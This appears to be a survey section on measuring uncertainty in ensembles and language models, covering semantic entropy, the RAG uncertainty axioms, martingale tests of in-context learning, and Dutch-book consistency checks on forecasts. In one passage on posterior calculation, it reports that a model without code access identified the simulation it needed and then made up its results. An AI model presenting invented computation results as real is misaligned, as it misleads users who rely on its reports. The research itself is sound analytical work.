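Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a diversity penalty to the training of their small language models to reward disagreement directly. Disagreement increased at every model size, but the ensemble members became worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of pooling them. They call the penalty pointless because most of the ensemble's additional uncertainty came from the damage to its members.

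Cheaper ensembles make the shortage of disagreement worse. One way to save computation is to train a single network first and split it into several members later, each of which sees the remaining data in a different order. The share of disagreement lost was roughly

0.857 · (shared fraction of training)^0.445

compared with fully separate training. Sharing the first half of training therefore costs about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing the first 90% would cost about 82%. Training only small add-on matrices after the split, a popular technique called LoRA, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. These figures come from small models that predict text byte by byte, but they suggest that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model will show much less disagreement than separately trained models.

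Separate training doesn't guarantee disagreement either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks of ordinary size made nearly identical predictions on graphs, such as sensors linked by roads. They still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors grew, and the ensemble then improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%. The study links this agreement to smoothing. On the PEMS data set, a Gaussian process adapted to graphs had much higher epistemic uncertainty and a better log-likelihood, so more disagreement would have been useful there.

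Gillis and Trappenberg's survey still rates deep ensembles as the gold standard, based on their calibration and their detection of out-of-distribution inputs. Neither criterion tests whether disagreement among ensemble members responds correctly to the amount of data or the size of the network. In Kirsch's MNIST ensembles, the AUROC for detecting clothing images rose slightly as mutual information fell.

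## Uncertainty scores for language models that break consistency rules (2024 to 2026)

Running an ensemble of large language models takes a lot of compute, so most uncertainty scores for generated text use a single model and measure how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether these scores, and the probabilities that language models state in words, follow consistency rules. Many of these rules apply when new evidence is added to the prompt without retraining the model, a situation that is rare with image classifiers.

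### How to score generated text

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Sequence entropy is the average of −ln P(answer) over several sampled answers. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers, so that each one is unlikely.

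Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. A common correction for an answer of N tokens is to take the Nth root of its probability. A later method, MARS, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning.

Paraphrases can also inflate an uncertainty score. Suppose a model is asked to name Manchester United's stadium and answers "Old Trafford" with probability 0.5, "Old Trafford Stadium" with probability 0.4 and "Wembley" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 1.36 bits, although the first two mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Here the groups have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

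Similarity-graph scores need only the text of the answers, so they also work for models whose owners don't reveal token probabilities. Each sampled answer is a point in a graph, and a second model rates the similarity of every pair. The degree score is 1 minus the average similarity. The eigenvalue score, which in effect counts distinct meanings, is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the similarities. Ten identical answers score 1, ten answers in four unrelated groups score 4, and partial similarity gives values in between. A third score, eccentricity, measures how far the answers lie from their common centre in a map derived from the graph.

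None of these scores isolates epistemic uncertainty, because a model's answers should also vary when the outcome itself is random.

### Adding a document to the prompt

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) studied how the added text affects uncertainty scores. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-chat and Mistral, two small open models that are now several generations old. They took 3,000 factual questions from each of three data sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA). For every question, they sampled ten answers and computed seven scores: sequence entropy and semantic entropy, each with and without MARS, and the three graph scores.

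The table gives average scores on PopQA. Soudani and colleagues chose the irrelevant and the right documents by hand.

| Model and score | No document | Irrelevant document | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, sequence entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
| Llama2-chat, eigenvalue score | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, sequence entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
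| Mistral, eigenvalue score | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

For both models, all seven scores fell when the document was irrelevant. For Mistral, the eigenvalue score could not distinguish an irrelevant document from the right one. A likely reason is that models tend to take their answers from whatever text is in the prompt, so ten sampled answers agree even if the text is irrelevant.

#### The five axioms

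Soudani and colleagues then proposed five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a document is added. The axioms assume the document is accurate and doesn't contradict itself. In their example, the document says Manchester United play at Old Trafford. The last two columns show how often Llama2-chat's scores changed in the required direction on PopQA, with documents found by Contriever, a standard search method.

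| Answer without document | Answer with document | Required uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Lower | 71.9% | 55.3% |
| Wembley | Wembley | Higher | 31.5% | 6.9% |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | Lower | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | Higher | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Any | The same, with an irrelevant document | About equal | (separate test) | (separate test) |

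The scores mostly did well where uncertainty should fall and badly where it should rise. A score that falls whenever the prompt gets longer would produce the same pattern, so the high percentages are weak evidence that the scores respond to a document's content.

The figures for kept wrong answers come from few cases. The PopQA percentages fit a total of 73 questions, so 6.9% would be five questions and 31.5% would be 23. On the other two data sets, the eigenvalue score rose in 12.9% and 24.4% of such cases, which is better but still far from the requirement.

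Another problem is that the main analysis identified contradictions by comparing the model's answer with the data set's reference answer, without checking what the document said. "Wembley" counted as contradicted even if the search returned a page that never mentions a stadium. Two results make it less likely that this explains the failure. With the hand-chosen right documents, all seven average scores for kept wrong answers still fell on PopQA, although none of the falls was statistically significant. The same two requirements also failed when Soudani and colleagues used a language classifier to detect contradictions in the text itself.

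The analysis of irrelevant documents covered only questions where Llama2-chat's answer stayed the same. The scores for these questions tended to rise. Sequence entropy, for example, went from 2.07 to 2.25 on Natural Questions and from 0.87 to 1.16 on TriviaQA. Scores rose significantly in 15 of the 21 combinations of score and data set and fell significantly in none. So the overall fall in the first table must come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer.

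However, a significance test is a poor way to check whether two values are about equal. On PopQA, sequence entropy rose from 0.897 to 0.909, and this difference of about 1% counted as a violation. Mistral met this requirement on PopQA but not on the other data sets.

#### The correction

The proposed repair multiplies the score by a factor that depends mostly on whether the document supports the new answer. In the best version, a separate fact-checking model called MiniCheck rates this support from 0 to 1, and the factor is

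1.2 − 0.05 · (similarity of old and new answer) − 0.05 · (support for old answer) − 0.9 · (support for new answer)

An unchanged answer with full support has its uncertainty cut to a fifth. An unchanged answer without support has it raised by 15%.

On PopQA, this correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for identifying wrong answers from 0.638 to 0.725, and that of the eigenvalue score from 0.624 to 0.722. Soudani and colleagues conclude that satisfying more axioms improves performance. But the share of kept wrong answers for which semantic entropy rose was 31.5% both before and after the correction. A 15% increase is often too small to reverse the fall in entropy when the document is added. For these questions, average semantic entropy fell from 4.10 to 3.38, and a 15% increase brings it back only to 3.89.

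The gain in AUROC probably comes more from MiniCheck than from the axioms. A model that checks answers against an accurate document detects wrong answers well even without the axioms, and MiniCheck has 18 times the weight of either other term. The weights were also tuned for both high AUROC and agreement with the axioms, so improvement in both is not independent evidence that the axioms are right.

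#### Which of the axioms are reasonable

Two reasonable rules about evidence are that an accurate document should make a model more confident in an answer the document supports and less confident in one it contradicts.

Soudani and colleagues derive the two axioms for changed answers differently, from a lemma they state without proof. According to this lemma, any wrong answer must have a higher uncertainty than any right one, even for different inputs. A score that met this condition would have an AUROC of 1, meaning that it would perfectly separate the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Probability theory does not guarantee that such a score exists.

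A forecaster that reports its exact chance of being right can still break the lemma. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 60% chance. Some of the 90% answers will be wrong and some of the 60% answers will be right. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence 8% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.70. A reasonable version of the lemma would require only that wrong answers be more uncertain on average.

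#### Newer models

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested newer models by comparing the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with and without a relevant document, on questions the model answered correctly both times. The axiom for supported answers requires this average to rise when the document is added. For Llama4-17B, the test statistic was 5.4 on TriviaQA and −2.8 on Natural Questions, meaning that relevant documents made correct answers more certain on average on TriviaQA but less certain on Natural Questions. Gemma3-27B's results also had opposite signs on the two data sets, though its result on Natural Questions was weaker.

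*URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in RAG systems, added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that the search returned. On two of three tasks, most systems became less accurate and less certain. This is more sensible than the behavior of the older models, in which useless text lowered the uncertainty scores. The comparison is loose because the prompt still contained the relevant documents.

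### The martingale test

A language model can get new evidence from an outside document but not from its own output, so reading its own output should not change its forecasts on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) turned this into a test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Several earlier papers had described it as a form of Bayesian inference.

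The test works like this:

1. Give the model a record of observations, such as coin flips, and note its forecast for the next one.
2. Let the model generate further observations itself and add them to the record.
3. Note its forecast for an observation after those.
4. Repeat this many times and average the later forecasts. The average should equal the first forecast.

The test is named after martingales, which are quantities whose expected change is zero. Exact Bayesian inference passes the test. With a flat prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, the forecast for heads is 0.667. The next forecast rises to 0.692 if the model generates a head and falls to 0.615 if it generates a tail. The model generates heads two thirds of the time, so the average of the next forecast is still 0.667.

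Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why this matters. To decide whether to stop the trial early, a company with results for 50 of 100 patients asks a language model to fill in the other 50. If the forecasts drift, the result depends on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, even though the order of patients is arbitrary. They call this an "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its forecasts by querying itself.

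Data generated by a model can also reveal its epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. After seeing 7 heads in 10 flips, an exact Bayesian model would generate some long continuations with 55% heads and others with 80%. Across many continuations, the share of heads would have a standard deviation of 0.13, the same as the model's posterior for the coin's chance of heads. A model that was certain of that chance would generate nearly the same share each time.

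#### Results on models up to GPT-4

Falck and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The data were coin flips with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of heads, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts about invented patients with or without a symptom and a disease. They compared each model's results with the range that an exact Bayesian model would produce from samples of the same size.

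With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common with 100 generated flips. On the normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient texts. The largest GPT-3 model did better on coin flips than its two successors, perhaps because they had also been trained to follow instructions.

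Epistemic uncertainty, measured from the spread of the continuations, fell as the prompt contained more coin flips, so the data-related principle broadly held here. But uncertainty fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would for a Bayesian, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained only a few flips. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to Bayesian behavior.

Some of the drift in long continuations may come from rare slips that accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a slip on each flip, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on short continuations.

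They conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, which is fair for these models and data. But drift doesn't make a model's probabilities contradictory, because a model that generates one token at a time always assigns consistent probabilities to whole sequences. Drift is a mistake only where order carries no information, as with these coins. A Bayesian who thinks that a coin is wearing down could rationally expect heads to become rarer.

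Passing the test proves little either. Suppose two models both forecast heads with probability 0.7, but one generates every flip independently and the other generates one flip and copies it forever. Both pass because their average forecast stays at 0.7. The first model's continuations always contain about 70% heads, which indicates that it has no epistemic uncertainty. The second model's continuations are all heads or all tails, which indicates that all 0.88 bits of its uncertainty are epistemic.

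#### Later versions of the test

In one of several replies, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that language models do behave like Bayesians on average over the possible orderings of the examples. Another, *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), applied the test to networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction. Their predictions became slightly too certain over the first few self-generated points, then stabilized.

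Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in context, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the early shift. Fine-tuning the model with a penalty on the drift also reduced it, without lowering accuracy.

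Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model a short summary of its own uncertainty. But the probabilities would also settle if the model just copied those answers, like the model that repeats its first coin flip. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related rule to reasoning. A model's initial opinion should not predict the direction in which its opinion changes as it reasons. If models that initially favour a claim reliably come to favour it more, their reasoning is entrenching the opinion instead of testing it.

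### Forecasts that contradict each other

A language model's forecast about 2028 can't be scored yet, but researchers can already check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both A and B.

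Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 50% and, in a separate conversation, gives its opposite 60%. A bettor sells the model two tickets, one that pays a dollar if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Priced at the model's probabilities, the tickets sell for 50 and 60 cents, so the bettor collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from Dutch books exactly when it obeys the laws of probability, so this requirement, unlike most in this field, is backed by a theorem.

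Paleka and colleagues used a more refined measure that assumes prices move as the bettor trades, and is stricter near 0% and 100%. They counted a check as failed if the inconsistency was at least as bad as in the 50% and 60% example. One of the models they tested was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On questions from prediction markets, it failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those on paraphrases. It failed only 27% of the checks on simple implications (if A guarantees B, then B must be at least as likely as A).

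More consistent models also tended to forecast better. Across models, failures of the conditional-probability check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. But not every kind of consistency is a guide to accuracy. For the check on opposites, which a model can pass perfectly by answering 50% to everything, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

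Paleka and colleagues tried to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by having it answer related questions and then adjusting all the answers to the nearest consistent set. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably on others. Although consistency was a sign of good forecasting, enforcing it this way did not reliably improve the forecasts.

### Tests on current models

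These failures persist in newer models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model was given 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They used 100 combinations of stock and date, and asked about 14 overlapping ranges per stock, each in a separate conversation.

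The measure is the profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. It also equals the smallest amount that makes the whole set of probabilities consistent when each can change by up to that amount. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Spreading the gap equally over the three numbers changes each by 0.011, which is the guaranteed profit.

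The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The best model was therefore off by about a fifth of a percentage point and the worst by about 20 points. Forecasting errors varied far less, but the rankings by profit and by forecasting error had a correlation of 0.91. Every model used its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may not reflect how each would perform with more reasoning.

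Random variation explains little of this, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts for 95% of the questions. The wording did matter. When the user added "my gut says the probability is around 70%", the model's incoherence rose about tenfold, and a remark about having had coffee also raised it. Even relevant information, such as the company's name or a news headline, made the forecasts less consistent with each other.

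Asking about all 14 ranges in one message reduced the inconsistency almost to the level of rounding errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same with forecasts about politics, technology and films. When questioned in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule tested. Within one conversation, Gemini contradicted itself in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma in one.

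Consistent probabilities within one conversation are weak evidence that a model has a coherent set of beliefs. After a model gives an event a 50% probability, it can derive the 50% for the opposite outcome from that answer, even if the first number was a poor guess. Asking in separate conversations is a better test of whether the model has a stable estimate. The model has the same weights and the same information about the event in each conversation, so new evidence cannot explain differences between its answers.

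#### Calculating a posterior

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their probabilities correctly. They invented protein classes with random properties, gave the model the exact statistical description of each class in the prompt, and let it choose experiments to find out which class a sample belonged to. In the simple version, the posterior can be calculated with a formula. Without reasoning, all five open models they tested ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining classes were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the correct values with it.

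In the hard version, the posterior requires a computer simulation. The table shows one example with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Invented protein | Bayesian reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

Without a way to run code, the model correctly identified the simulation it needed but made up the results. When it could run code, it wrote a correct program and came close to the reference.

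This is a large improvement on the models of 2024, but the test was narrower than the martingale test. The prompt supplied the prior and all the probabilities, so the model only had to calculate. A question such as the name of a stadium comes with no prior over the answers, and skill with Bayes' rule isn't enough for a model to estimate how reliable its own memory is.

### Conversational agents and the two-way split

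The questions discussed so far were complete when the model received them, but questions in real conversations often aren't. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which researchers already dispute for ordinary classifiers, stops making sense once a model can ask the user questions.

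Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. If the model knows the release dates in two countries, the dates differ, and the user is equally likely to mean either country, the model has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. This uncertainty looks aleatoric because more training would not reduce it, but it also looks epistemic because a single follow-up question would remove it. Borrowing an argument from engineering, they note that one could call the uncertainty epistemic until the agent stops asking questions and aleatoric from then on, at least until it thinks of another question, but the label would then depend on what the agent plans to do.

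According to a 2020 study, 56% of the test questions in the Natural Questions dataset are ambiguous. In a 2024 study, the best model tested, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That model is now out of date, but better knowledge alone would not solve the problem, because only the user knows what they meant.

They propose three directions for research instead:

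- Measure how much of the uncertainty comes from an incomplete request, including doubt about which task the user has in mind.
- Work out which follow-up questions are worth asking, and when to stop before the user loses patience.
- Have models explain their remaining uncertainty in words, including which answers are possible and what would decide between them.

The film example is a good argument against the labels but not against the mathematics. The mutual information between the release date and the user's country is 1 bit, and the mutual information between the release date and the model's weights is 0. Both numbers are well defined, and together they imply that the agent should ask the user and that more training would not help. Anyone who calls uncertainty "reducible" just has to specify whether training, searching or asking would reduce it. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves suggest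 using mutual information to choose follow-up questions.

They also concede that the old terms remain useful for training, particularly for choosing which examples to label, and that an automated system with a fixed threshold needs a number rather than an explanation. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) also argue for studying interactive settings, and they extend the argument to agents that use tools over many steps. An agent's uncertainty can come from the user, the tools or the model, and it changes as the task proceeds. They observe that most research on uncertainty in language models still tests one question and one answer at a time.
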